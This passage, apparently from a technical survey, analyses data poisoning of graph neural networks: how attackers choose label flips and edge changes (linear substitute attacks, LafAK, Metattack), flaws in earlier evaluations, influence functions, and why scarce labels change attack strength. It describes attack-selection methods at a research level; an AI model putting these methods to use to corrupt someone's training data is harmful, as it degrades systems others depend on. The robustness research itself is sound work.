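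| (0.8, 0.2) | A | 0.27 | 0.10 | (0.53, 0.10) | (0.27, 0.37) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | A | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.40) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | B | 0.10 | 0.35 | (0.20, 0.35) | (0.10, 0.45) |

One flip makes the substitute misclassify both test nodes of class A. To find such flips, the attacker looks for those that most reduce the total score of the true classes. For a flip from $a$ to $b$, the change in that total is

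$$c_l=\sum_{i:\,y_i=b}Q_{il}-\sum_{i:\,y_i=a}Q_{il}$$

Flipping an A label gives 0.10 − 0.27 − 0.20 = −0.37, while flipping the B label gives only 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the attacker flips an A label.

The effects of separate flips add up, so the attacker can rank the flips once and take those with the most negative effects until the budget runs out. Lingam and colleagues proved that this is the best choice for the substitute model when each label has one fixed wrong class. They also proved that an ordinary linear-programming solver finds the best flips when the attacker chooses the wrong class too.

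The label flips that work best against the substitute model may not work best against a real GCN. A flip can lower the total score without adding errors, because a node's score can drop while the model still classifies it correctly. The defender's model is also nonlinear and normally trains with a different loss. An attack therefore shows only that accuracy can fall at least this far. Certificates, such as those in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), prove limits on what any attacker could do.

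In the main experiments, the attacker knows the graph, the features and even the true classes of the test nodes. When Lingam and colleagues replaced the true test classes with predicted ones, the linear attack did almost as much harm. Hiding the graph weakened the attack more. With a budget of 15% of the labels, an attacker who built a substitute graph by linking each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar features lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 67.8%, compared with 59.8% for an attacker who knew the real graph.

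### Label propagation and gradients

Some attacks use an even simpler substitute, label propagation, which spreads the known labels through the graph without training any weights. Its predictions are therefore also weighted sums of labels. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019), Liu, Si and colleagues attacked this kind of model on a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Only 50 of the 50,000 training images had labels, and flipping two of them raised the error to around 50%, no better than guessing. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) proposes an attack on such models that takes less computation and needs only common matrix operations.

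An attacker can also use label propagation in place of a GNN. In *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (2022), Liu, Huang and Yi calculated how strongly each known label affects the propagation error, then changed the labels with the largest gradients to the class with the highest number, an arbitrary target. Their attack also worked when it used only the node features to decide which nodes were similar.

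The attack most similar to Metattack is a gradient attack by Lingam and colleagues, which differentiates through 15 steps of training the actual GCN. Although it targets the defender's real model, it did less harm on average than the linear attack. Lingam and colleagues suggested that this is partly because the attacker can solve the linear problem exactly, while the gradient search often gets stuck on poor choices.

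### How far accuracy falls

Lingam and colleagues gave the defender 280 labels on Cora-ML, 140 for training and 140 for validation, and let the attacker flip a share of all of them. A budget of 5% therefore changes 14 labels, about seven of them in the training half. The defender tuned the model after the attack. These were the accuracies in 2024:

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
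| Flipped training labels, on average | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 42 |
| Linear attack, flips between two classes | 76.6% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
| LafAK | 76.4% | 74.0% | 67.5% | 63.5% | 52.8% |
| Label propagation attack from 2019 | 80.5% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 57.6% |

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) re-ran several of these attacks in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* to test their training method, CoLAT. In their tests, a GCN with clean labels scored 82.7% on the same splits, so the linear attack lowers the score by about 6 points at 5% and 35 points at 30%.

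The single flip in the 93-node graph also changed about 5% of the training labels, but it caused a 17-point drop. This is consistent with scarce labels making a model easier to manipulate. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the small graph had a different number of classes and the attacker there found the best flip by trying every option.

Label flips also lowered accuracy where labels were plentiful. The citation graph OGBN-ArXiv has 169,343 papers and 90,941 training labels. Lingam and colleagues reduced accuracy on it to 48.2% with a 5% budget, while random flips left it at 66.9%. Bissessur and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a related attack, which reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 70.0% at 5%. They had to split the graph into parts and attack each separately, which may have weakened the attack.

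Label attacks seem to carry over to other models better than edge attacks do. When Bissessur and colleagues used LafAK to flip 30% of the labels on Cora-ML, accuracy fell to almost the same level for a graph attention network (53.0%) and a GCN (52.0%). Metattack's edge changes barely affected attention networks, although the budgets of the two attacks are very different. The poisoned labels are also hard to detect from the graph as a whole. A 5% budget lowered the share of Cora-ML edges that join nodes with the same label only from 82% to 80%, and a defender doesn't know the original share.

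### Six errors in earlier evaluations

Many earlier results were unreliable because researchers had tested the attacks against an unrealistic defender. Lingam and colleagues identified six errors:

| Error | Correction | Likely effect on the attack's apparent strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set much larger than the training set, such as 500 nodes against 140 | Sets of equal size | Too weak, if the validation labels are clean |
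| No standard deviation across splits | Ten splits, with their spread | Could go either way |
| Tests only on undefended models | Tests on defended models too | Too strong |
| Same number of labels for every class | Labels on randomly chosen nodes | Too strong |
| Default settings, tuned for clean labels | Tuning after the attack | Too strong |
| Clean validation labels | Flips in both sets | Too weak |

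Using the same number of training labels for every class exaggerated the attacks' effects most. Choosing the training nodes at random instead changed the results of the more sophisticated attacks by up to 17 points, but it affected random flips less. LafAK flips labels between the two most common classes, which have fewer labels than usual when class sizes are equal. If each of these classes has 20 labels, 14 flips change 35% of their combined labels, compared with only 20% if each has 35.

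Tuning also weakened the attacks considerably, even though the defender tried only 20 combinations of settings. After tuning, the attack from Liu, Huang and Yi did no better than random label flips at budgets of 5% and 15%.

Clean validation labels had the opposite effect, because the defender can use them to detect when the model starts to fit false labels. The scenario is also implausible, because a defender with clean validation labels could discard the poisoned training set and train on the validation nodes instead. With just 20 clean labels per class, a GCN trained this way reached 85.3% on Cora-ML, 75.6% on Citeseer and 82.4% on Pubmed.

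On Cora-ML, correcting the errors reduced LafAK's effect by about 9 points on average across models. With a 5% budget, for example, accuracy under LafAK was 66.4% before the corrections and 76.4% after. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023), reported differences of up to 19.37% on this graph. At some budgets on Citeseer and Pubmed, however, LafAK did more harm after the corrections.

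These errors matter most when labels are sparse. A validation set of 500 nodes would add little to 50,000 training labels, but it is more than three times the size of a training set of 140. The choice of labelled nodes also has more influence when there are few of them, so results from a single split can mislead. Tuning becomes less reliable too, because measured accuracy varies more on a small validation set. If a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone shifts its measured accuracy by about 3.4 points with 140 validation nodes, compared with 0.6 points with 5,000. Researchers who make these errors when studying label scarcity could therefore mistake an effect of their test setup for a weakness of the model.

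### Why flips between two classes can do more harm

In the corrected experiments, Lingam and colleagues found that attacks limited to swapping labels between two classes did more harm on average than attacks that could flip any label to any class. The less restricted attacker should never do worse, since they could always make the same swaps.

One reason is that spreading flips across many classes dilutes them. Suppose 20 similar nodes of class A have labels, and the attacker changes 11 of them. If all 11 become class B, then B outnumbers A by 11 to 9. If the attacker spreads them over six other classes, none gets more than two, and A still wins with nine. In general, when the attacker flips a share $\varepsilon$ of a class evenly among $s$ wrong classes, the right class stays ahead as long as

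$$1-\varepsilon>\frac{\varepsilon}{s},\quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon<\frac{s}{s+1}$$

This limit is 50% for one wrong class and 86% for six. Relatedly, Lingam and colleagues proved that random flips do the most harm to an ideal classifier when each class's labels flip to only one wrong class. Their proof builds on work by Oyen and colleagues (2022), who showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that false labels do more harm when concentrated where they can move the boundary between classes.

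The proof doesn't cover carefully chosen flips, and the substitute seems to matter more for these. The unrestricted attack has more freedom to exploit details of the substitute that the real model doesn't share. At a 30% budget, switching from the substitute's squared-error loss to the defender's usual loss restored 9.9 points of accuracy under the unrestricted attack but lowered it by a further 2.2 points under the two-class attack. At budgets from 5% to 20%, the unrestricted attack did more harm than the two-class attack to an untuned GCN, but not to a tuned one.

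The advantage of two-class flips is not consistent, however. Bissessur and colleagues obtained these accuracies for an undefended GCN in 2026:

| Graph (clean accuracy) | Flips allowed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (82.7%) | Two classes | 76.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| | Any class | 75.9% | 66.7% | 49.3% | 35.6% |
| Citeseer (74.1%) | Two classes | 74.0% | 67.2% | 36.8% | 33.2% |
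| | Any class | 68.4% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 41.0% |
| Pubmed (79.4%) | Two classes | 73.5% | 69.4% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| | Any class | 74.8% | 74.3% | 60.2% | 49.9% |

On Pubmed, two-class flips did more harm than unrestricted flips at every budget, but on Cora-ML, unrestricted flips did much more harm at budgets of 20% and 30%. On Citeseer, the more harmful kind of flip depended on the budget. A model that withstands one kind may therefore still be vulnerable to the other, and a fair test of its robustness has to include both.

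## How much one labelled example can move a model

In the experiment by Lingam and colleagues on a 93-node graph, one false label out of 19 lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 17 points. Having fewer labels makes a model easier for some attackers to manipulate, but not for others. A very simple classifier is enough to check this.

### A classifier that averages its examples

Suppose a classifier has one feature and two classes. It represents each class by the mean of its K labelled examples and assigns every other node to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 0 and 10, so the boundary lies at 5. An attacker then moves one labelled example of the first class by 10, perhaps by changing that node's edges in the graph.

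With five examples per class, the first mean rises from 0 to 2 and the boundary moves from 5 to 6. With 20, the mean rises only to 0.5 and the boundary moves to 5.25. With a single example, the first mean rises to 10, so the two means coincide and the classifier can no longer separate the classes. In general, moving $m$ examples by a distance $D$ gives

$$\text{shift of the boundary}=\frac{mD}{2K}$$

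The shift depends on $m/K$, the share of the class's examples that the attacker moves. If the attacker can always move 20% of them, K no longer matters:

| Examples per class | Boundary after one example moves | Examples in a 20% budget | Boundary after 20% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, the means coincide | 0.2 | Not possible |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 5.25 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 5.05 | 20 | 6 |

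False labels follow the same pattern. If the attacker relabels one example at 0 as the second class, the boundary moves from 5 to 4.17 when K is 5 and to 4.76 when K is 20. Relabelling 20% of the first class moves it to 4.17 for both values of K.

Whether scarce labels help the attacker depends on whether the attack budget is a fixed number of labels or a fixed share of them. A fixed number makes sense if each change requires a separate effort, such as bribing someone or hacking an account. If the attacker instead controls part of the labelling process, such as one in 20 crowd workers, a fixed share is more realistic because the number of false labels grows with the total.

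Setting the attack budget as a fixed percentage of the labels is impractical when there are very few of them. Five per cent of 140 labels is seven, but 5% of seven labels is less than one, so the attacker either does nothing or exceeds the budget. In few-shot learning, changing even one label affects a large share of the support set, such as half of it in a 2-way 1-shot task.

A shifted boundary may not cause many more errors. Suppose both classes are equally common and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 3. A boundary at 5 misclassifies 4.8% of nodes, and a boundary at 6 misclassifies 5.7%. Moving one example out of five shifts the boundary a lot but lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

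Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a similar rule for learners in general. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most a constant multiple of $N/n$ insertions and removals. If $n$ is 50 and the constant is 1, a training set of 50 tolerates at most one change and a set of 5,000 at most 100, which is 2% in both cases. They proved the rule for several simple problems, including one in which each class follows a bell curve. The rule assumes independent examples, but changing one edge in a graph can alter several training examples at once.

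### Edges per labelled node

Papers on edge attacks usually set the budget as a share of the edges. That may look proportional, but removing labels leaves the edges in place, so the attacker can still make the same number of changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, used the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. A budget of 5% allows about 253 changes:

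| Labelled nodes | Changes per labelled node | Inserted nodes' share of the average | Budget for one change per labelled node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 (10% of nodes) | 1.0 | 17% | 4.9% of edges |
| 140 (20 per class) | 1.8 | 26% | 2.8% of edges |
| 7 (1 per class) | 36 | 88% | 0.14% of edges |

The third column assumes that the attacker uses every change to add false neighbours to the labelled nodes, divided evenly among them, and that the model takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours. A node in this graph has about four neighbours, so 36 false ones would make up most of the average.

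These figures come from arithmetic, not from measurements of harm. A model trained on seven labels may already be so inaccurate that an attack can't make it much worse, and an attacker might do more damage by changing edges elsewhere. However, when Li and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes and ran Metattack with a 5% budget, 251 of its 253 changes touched at least one training node. They also proved, for a simplified graph, that inserting edges between classes distorts a smaller training set more than a larger one.

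Researchers usually set label budgets, unlike edge budgets, as a share of the labels. Lingam and colleagues, for example, allowed flips of 5% to 30%. If a study cuts the number of labels from 140 to 70 and keeps both percentages constant, the edge attacker can make twice as many changes per labelled node, while the label attacker can still flip the same share. Label scarcity could then affect the two attacks differently simply because of how the researchers set the budgets.

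### Influence functions

In the class-mean classifier, every example has the same weight. In most models, some count for much more than others, and influence functions estimate how much without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics to modern machine learning. If a model with weights $\hat\theta$ minimises the average loss over $n$ training examples, removing example $z$ changes the weights by approximately

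$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is large for examples that the model fits badly, so mislabelled and ambiguous examples tend to have more influence. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the training set resists a change in each direction. An example has more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction where the other examples vary little. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example:

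$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

To estimate the effect of a false label, the attacker subtracts the influence of the true example from that of the false one.

The factor $1/n$ generalizes the argument that each example has outsized influence when labels are few. The estimates for separate examples add up, so changing $m$ similar examples has an effect proportional to $m/n$. As in the class-mean calculation, changing a fixed number of examples has less effect as $n$ grows, while changing a fixed share has roughly the same effect. There can be exceptions because $H$ and the gradients also depend on which examples have labels.

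Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, adapted the method to linearised GCNs. Removing an edge changes the averaged features of nearby nodes. Chen et al. treat this change as removing each affected training example and adding it back with its new features. They do this only for labelled nodes, because only those serve as training examples.

One study used influence estimates from a linearised GCN to choose which labelled nodes to remove before training an ordinary GCN. On Cora, removing 10% of the 140 labelled nodes this way lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 59.8%, while removing 10% at random lowered it only to 80.3%. On Pubmed, removing the same share lowered accuracy only from 79.8% to 77.2%, even though that model had just 60 labels.

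One possible reason is that all three citation graphs had 20 labels per class. An attacker who can remove 10% of the labels can remove 14 on Cora, or 70% of one class, but only six on Pubmed, or 30% of one class. The total number of labels may therefore matter less than how many the attacker can remove from a single class.

### Leverage in ridge regression

In ridge regression, the substitute model in the linear label attack, an exact formula gives the effect of removing an example. The leverage of labelled node $l$, with averaged features $\hat x_l$, is

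$$h_l=\hat x_l^\top\big(\hat X_L^\top\hat X_L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat x_l$$

A labelled node's leverage is the weight of its own label in the model's prediction for it. Leverage runs from 0 to 1, and when it is near 1, the label almost completely determines the prediction. In the earlier example with $\lambda=1$, two labelled nodes of class A had the features (1, 0), and one of class B had (0, 1). Each A node has a leverage of 1/3. The B node has a higher leverage, 1/2, because no other example shares its features. With K identical examples, each has a leverage of $1/(K+\lambda)$.

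The leverages can't add up to more than the number of features, so their average is small when there are many more labels than features. The citation graph OGBN-ArXiv has 128 features and 90,941 training labels, which limits the average leverage to 0.0014. Cora has 1,433 features, so this limit has no effect with 140 labels, and most labelled nodes could have leverages close to 1 if the penalty is weak.

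For one class's scores, removing node $l$ changes the weights by exactly

$$\theta^*_{-l}-\theta^*=-\frac{\big(\hat X_L^\top\hat X_L+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat x_l\,(y_l-\hat y_l)}{1-h_l}$$

where $y_l$ is 1 if the node has that class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_l$ is the model's score. The influence function gives the same expression without the denominator. It is therefore accurate when leverage is low, but it underestimates the effect when leverage is high.

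### Where the approximation fails

The class-mean classifier shows how large this error can be. Suppose a class has four examples at 0 and one at 10, so its mean is 2. Removing the example at 10 lowers the mean by 2, but the influence function predicts a fall of 1.6. The prediction would be 95% of the true change in a class of 20 examples, and half of it in a class of two. In a class of $K$ examples, the leverage is $1/K$, and dividing the prediction by $1-1/K$ always gives the true change.

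In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) applied this correction to logistic regression and similar models. They tested it on images, emails and sound recordings by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and retraining. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the corrected ones were close to the true values. When they trained on ever smaller samples of a film review dataset, the ordinary estimates got worse and the corrected ones stayed accurate.

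A defender can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a model, to look for poisoned examples. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training set, and ordinary influence functions underestimated its effect. When labels are scarce, the estimates are therefore likely to make poisoned examples look less harmful than they are.

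Chen and colleagues, by contrast, proved an upper limit on the error of their edge estimates and found no significant link between that limit and the number of training nodes. The actual error may still depend on the number of training nodes, which they didn't vary in their experiments. On Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, their estimates ranked nodes and edges much as retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. Both papers found that stronger regularisation makes influence functions more accurate.

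The basic theory also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is not true of most GNNs. In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested the older graph method on a four-layer GCN. Its predictions had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with the actual changes in two measures of how information spreads through the graph. Their method reached correlations of up to 0.95 but became less accurate as they changed more edges at once. With 100 insertions on Cora, the correlation was 0.84.

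### What weakens the argument

Regularisation can reduce the influence of a single example. Suppose features are binary and no labelled node has more than one. In ridge regression with $\lambda=5$, a feature present in 20 examples keeps 80% of its unregularised weight, while one present in a single example keeps only 17%. This helps when a falsely labelled example is the only one with its feature. It doesn't help when every class has just one example, because the penalty shrinks the weights learned from true and false labels equally, so the class with the higher score stays the same.

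Using a fixed pre-trained encoder to turn raw data into features can also help, because the attacker can then corrupt only the small classifier on top. Better features also separate the classes more clearly. If the standard deviation in the class-mean example were 1 instead of 3, moving the boundary from 5 to 6 would cause almost no errors. Under the rule from Wang and colleagues, better features let the learner tolerate a larger share of poisoned examples because it needs fewer clean ones.

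However, a model with a fixed encoder can still be vulnerable. In 2017, Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of a pre-trained image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For each of 591 test pictures that the model classified correctly, they tried to reverse the prediction by changing one training picture too slightly for a person to notice. This worked for 57% of the test pictures. Changing two training pictures worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one. These attacks targeted one test picture at a time, so they don't imply a similar fall in overall accuracy. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder with more training examples, but they tested only one training-set size.

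With perfect features, a model only has to learn the name of each class from the labels. Wang and colleagues proved that even if an encoder groups $k$ classes perfectly, poisoning about $1/k$ of the examples is enough to defeat any learner that takes the class names from the labels.

The argument is even weaker for attacks that bypass the labels. Heo and colleagues split an edge's effect into the same two parts as Metattack's gradient, one through the weights and one directly through the graph. Only the first comes from the labelled nodes. On Cora, the two effects were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so an edge could have a large effect through the graph and almost none through the weights.

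These results are for individual edges, not for a full attack. When 10% of the nodes had labels, Metattack did almost all its damage through the model's weights, because it chose edges that would change them. An evasion attack leaves the weights fixed and can act only through the graph, so Li and colleagues advise evasion attackers not to waste changes on training nodes. Scarce labels can still affect an evasion attack, but only indirectly, if they produced a poorer model.

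### Bad luck without an attacker

A model with few labels also varies more from one choice of labelled nodes to another. In the class-mean classifier, if the examples in each class have a standard deviation of $s$, chance alone gives the boundary a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

With $s=3$, this gives:

| Examples per class | Typical shift by chance | Average error without an attacker | Shift from moving one example | Shift from moving 20% |
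|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 9.4% | 5 | Not possible |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 5.0% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 4.8% | 0.05 | 1 |

With five examples per class, moving one shifts the boundary about as much as an ordinary unlucky draw of examples does. With 20 per class, moving one shifts it less than chance variation does. An attacker who can always move 20% of the examples shifts the boundary by the same amount however many there are, but the shift is easiest to detect with 100 per class, where chance has little effect. A model trained with few labels can therefore be unreliable without being easier to attack.

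Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, showed how much the choice of examples can matter for images. One of the methods they tested, prototypical networks, represents each class by the mean of its support images, much like the class-mean classifier. They gave it tasks with five classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, and 400 candidate support images per class. The search replaced one support image at a time with whichever candidate gave the lowest accuracy, and another search looked for the highest. All the images were real and unaltered. The results on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot image dataset, were:

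| Support images per class | Worst choice found | Average random choice | Best choice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |

The worst results come from a deliberate search, not ordinary sampling noise. The search used the correct labels of the query images to find a bad choice among the roughly 10 trillion ways to pick one image from each class. This resembles an attack in which the attacker controls which examples get labels but can't alter them.

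The gap between the average and worst results was 59 points with one image per class, 62 with five and 56 with ten. The search could always replace the whole support set, and the class-mean calculation predicts a roughly constant gap when the replaceable share is fixed. On another image dataset, miniImageNet, the gap grew from 49 points with one image per class to 61 with ten. Average accuracy there was only 53% with one image, so it could not fall as far.

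To separate the effect of an attack from that of an unlucky choice of labelled nodes, researchers can train the model on the same labelled nodes with and without the attack, measure the drop in accuracy, and repeat this for many random choices of nodes. Comparing a clean model trained on one set of nodes with an attacked model trained on another would mix the two effects, and the error would be largest with the fewest labels.

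## What happens to attacks when the number of labels is varied

The class-mean calculations predict that a fixed number of changes does more harm when fewer nodes have labels. Li and colleagues tested this on real graphs in 2023. They trained GCNs with labels for between 10% and 90% of the nodes in Cora, and let the attacks on each GCN change up to 10% of the edges. The attacks did less damage as labels were added, until about half the nodes had them. Beyond that, the stronger of the two main attacks became more harmful again.

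### Damage at nine label rates

Both attacks poison the graph. One is the pseudo-label version of Metattack, and the other uses projected gradients. The graph is the largest connected part of Cora, so the budget is about 506 changes:

| Training nodes | Clean accuracy | Under Metattack | Drop | Under projected gradients | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6% | 71.6% | 11.9 | 77.9% | 5.6 |
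| 20% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 5.3 | 82.3% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 84.6% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 5.5 | 86.2% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 4.2 | 86.9% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 4.9 | 88.0% | 0.0 |
| 70% | 90.0% | 81.9% | 8.1 | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 8.4 | 88.9% | 0.0 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 79.4% | 14.3 | 93.5% | 0.1 |

Doubling the share of nodes used for training from 10% to 20% more than halved Metattack's damage. Adding more made little difference until the damage began to rise at 70%. The projected-gradient attack weakened almost steadily and had practically no effect once half the nodes had labels.

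The curve was similar on Citeseer, where Metattack's damage was 7.1 points at 10%, 2.0 at 50% and 5.8 at 90%. On PolBlogs, however, Metattack's damage hardly changed, at 24.6 points, 21.4 and 22.2 respectively. This may be because PolBlogs has so many edges that the same percentage budget allows about 1.4 changes per node, compared with 0.2 on Cora. The weaker projected-gradient attack did less damage on PolBlogs as the number of labels increased, falling from 14.2 points to 6.5 and then 5.6.

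### Where the changed edges go

When 10% of the nodes are training nodes, about 19% of random pairs include at least one of them. Almost all the changes made by the two attacks did:

| Attack on Cora | Budget | Between two training nodes | Between a training node and another node | Between two other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 5% | 13 | 238 | 2 |
| | 10% | 60 | 442 | 3 |
| | 20% | 79 | 919 | 15 |
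| Projected gradients | 5% | 70 | 172 | 3 |
| | 10% | 122 | 365 | 8 |
| | 20% | 241 | 755 | 12 |

Li and colleagues also tracked how this pattern changed with the size of the training set. They divided each group's share of the changes by its share of the graph's original edges, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. For pairs of test nodes, Metattack's score was 0.007 with 10% training nodes, 0.9 with 50% and 8.9 with 90%. The scores at 90% imply that about 70% of its changes involved at least one of the few nodes outside the training set. The projected-gradient attack kept changing edges between training nodes, which accounted for about nine in ten of its changes.

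Metattack can switch because it tries to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes but also counts each edge's effect on the weights. Li and colleagues tested weaker versions with a 10% budget on Cora, either fixing the weights or using the loss on the training nodes:

| Version of the attack | Drop with 10% training nodes | Drop with 80% training nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-node loss, fixed weights | 3.9 | −0.7 |
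| Pseudo-label loss, fixed weights | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Training-node loss, gradient through training | 10.2 | 0.5 |

Both versions that targeted the training nodes worked when there were few of them and failed when there were many. The version that targeted the test nodes worked only when there were many training nodes. Only the full attack reduced accuracy substantially in both cases, by about 12 and 8.5 points. The negative value means that accuracy was slightly higher after the attack, so differences of less than a point are probably noise.

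These results assume that the attacker knows which nodes have labels. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who planned with randomly chosen training nodes that didn't match the defender's. On Cora and Citeseer, both attacks then did little more harm than random changes. A defender with few labels may therefore be much safer if the attacker can't tell which nodes are labeled.

### Edges that work in one direction

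An edge between a training node and a test node affects the averages of both. To find out which effect does the damage, Li and colleagues turned Metattack's changes between training and test nodes into one-way edges. In one version, only the training nodes received features through these edges, and in the other, only the test nodes did. They trained the GCN on 10% of the nodes.

On both Cora and Citeseer, the attack was much weaker when only the test nodes received the features, and more harmful than the original attack when only the training nodes received them. Metattack's strength at this label rate therefore comes from its effect on the training nodes.

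Li and colleagues suggest that two-way edges do less harm because they can push training and test nodes in the same direction. In the class-mean classifier, class A lies at 0 and class B at 10. Suppose false edges move the training nodes of class A to 6 and those of class B to 4. The classifier then learns the classes the wrong way round and misclassifies almost every unchanged test node. If the edges also move the test nodes to 6 and 4, the classifier's rule fits them, although the classes are harder to separate. In the real experiment this effect can only be partial, because at a 5% budget, for example, 238 changes can directly reach at most about one in nine of the nodes outside the training set.

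### Why a small training set is easier to distort

Li and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simplified graph with two classes. Every node has $k$ neighbours, and a share $h \geq 1/2$ of them belong to its own class. Node features follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ in one class and $\mu_1$ in the other. Both curves have the same spread, and the features of different nodes are independent. The attacker increases the number of edges by a share $\Delta$, distributes the new edges evenly over the training nodes and always joins nodes of different classes.

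A graph with $N$ nodes has $Nk/2$ edges, so the attacker adds $\Delta Nk/2$. Each new edge has two ends, and a share $t$ of the nodes are training nodes, so each training node gains

$$m=\frac{\Delta k}{t}$$

neighbours of the wrong class. If a training node belongs to the class with mean $\mu_0$, the average over the node and its neighbours now has the mean

$$\frac{(1+hk)\,\mu_0+(k-hk+m)\,\mu_1}{k+1+m}$$

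For a test node, $m$ is zero. The difference between the two means is

$$\frac{m}{k+1+m}\cdot\frac{1+hk}{k+1}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

This grows with $m$, which grows as $t$ shrinks. The extra neighbours also reduce the spread of the training averages, so they differ even more from the test averages. Li and colleagues combined the two effects using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and proved that this divergence always rises as the training set gets smaller.

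For example, suppose each node has four neighbours, 80% of them from its own class, and the attacker adds 5% more edges:

| Training nodes | Wrong-class neighbours added to each | Other class's share of a training node's average |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 22% |
| 20% | 1 | 30% |
| 10% | 2 | 40% |
| 5% | 4 | 53% |
| 1% | 20 | 83% |

The theorem is about the difference between training and test nodes, but a larger difference doesn't always cause more errors. In this example, the two classes' training means move towards each other by equal amounts, so their midpoint doesn't move. With 10% training nodes, a classifier that picks the nearer mean therefore makes the same predictions as before. With 5%, the means have passed each other, and the classifier gets almost every node wrong. A GCN under a less even attack would probably fail more gradually.

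As with the class-mean classifier, the result depends on how the budget is set. If the attacker could add edges only in proportion to the number of training nodes, $m$ would stay the same and the size of the training set would not matter.

The same reasoning explains why Metattack becomes more harmful again at high label rates. When 90% of nodes are used for training, only about 250 remain outside the training set, and the attacker can make about two changes per remaining node. The 14.3-point drop therefore reflects the small number of targets and doesn't mean that plentiful labels make a model fragile. The estimate is also less precise than the others, since each test node accounts for at least 0.4 points.

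### Equal numbers of changes per labelled node

In the main experiment, fewer labels also meant more changes per labelled node. Li and colleagues also reported results for other budgets and for the common split with 20 labels per class, which makes a rough correction possible. These are their results for Metattack on Cora:

| Labelled nodes | Edge budget | Changes per labelled node | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Drop |
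|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 497 | 10% | 1.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% | 5.3 |
| 248 | 5% | 1.0 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 7.2 |
| 248 | 10% | 2.0 | 83.6% | 71.6% | 11.9 |
| 140 | 5% | 1.8 | 81.2% | 63.8% | 17.4 |

With a 10% budget, halving the labels from 497 to 248 increased the drop by 6.6 points. With a budget of one change per labelled node, halving them increased the drop by only 1.9 points. Most of the apparent effect of having fewer labels between these two label rates therefore comes from how the budget is set. The results on Citeseer are similar, with increases of 4.7 and 1.0 points.

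This doesn't explain the result for 140 labels. The attacker there had slightly fewer changes per labelled node than in the row above, yet accuracy fell by 5.5 points more. The gap was wider on Citeseer, where a 5% budget lowered accuracy by 17.7 points with 120 labels, while a 10% budget lowered it by only 7.1 points with 211.

However, the split with 20 labels per class also differs in other ways. It gives every class the same number of labels, which exaggerated the effect of label flips in experiments by Lingam and colleagues and might matter here too. A fair test would start with one set of labelled nodes and remove some at random, keeping the same test nodes throughout.

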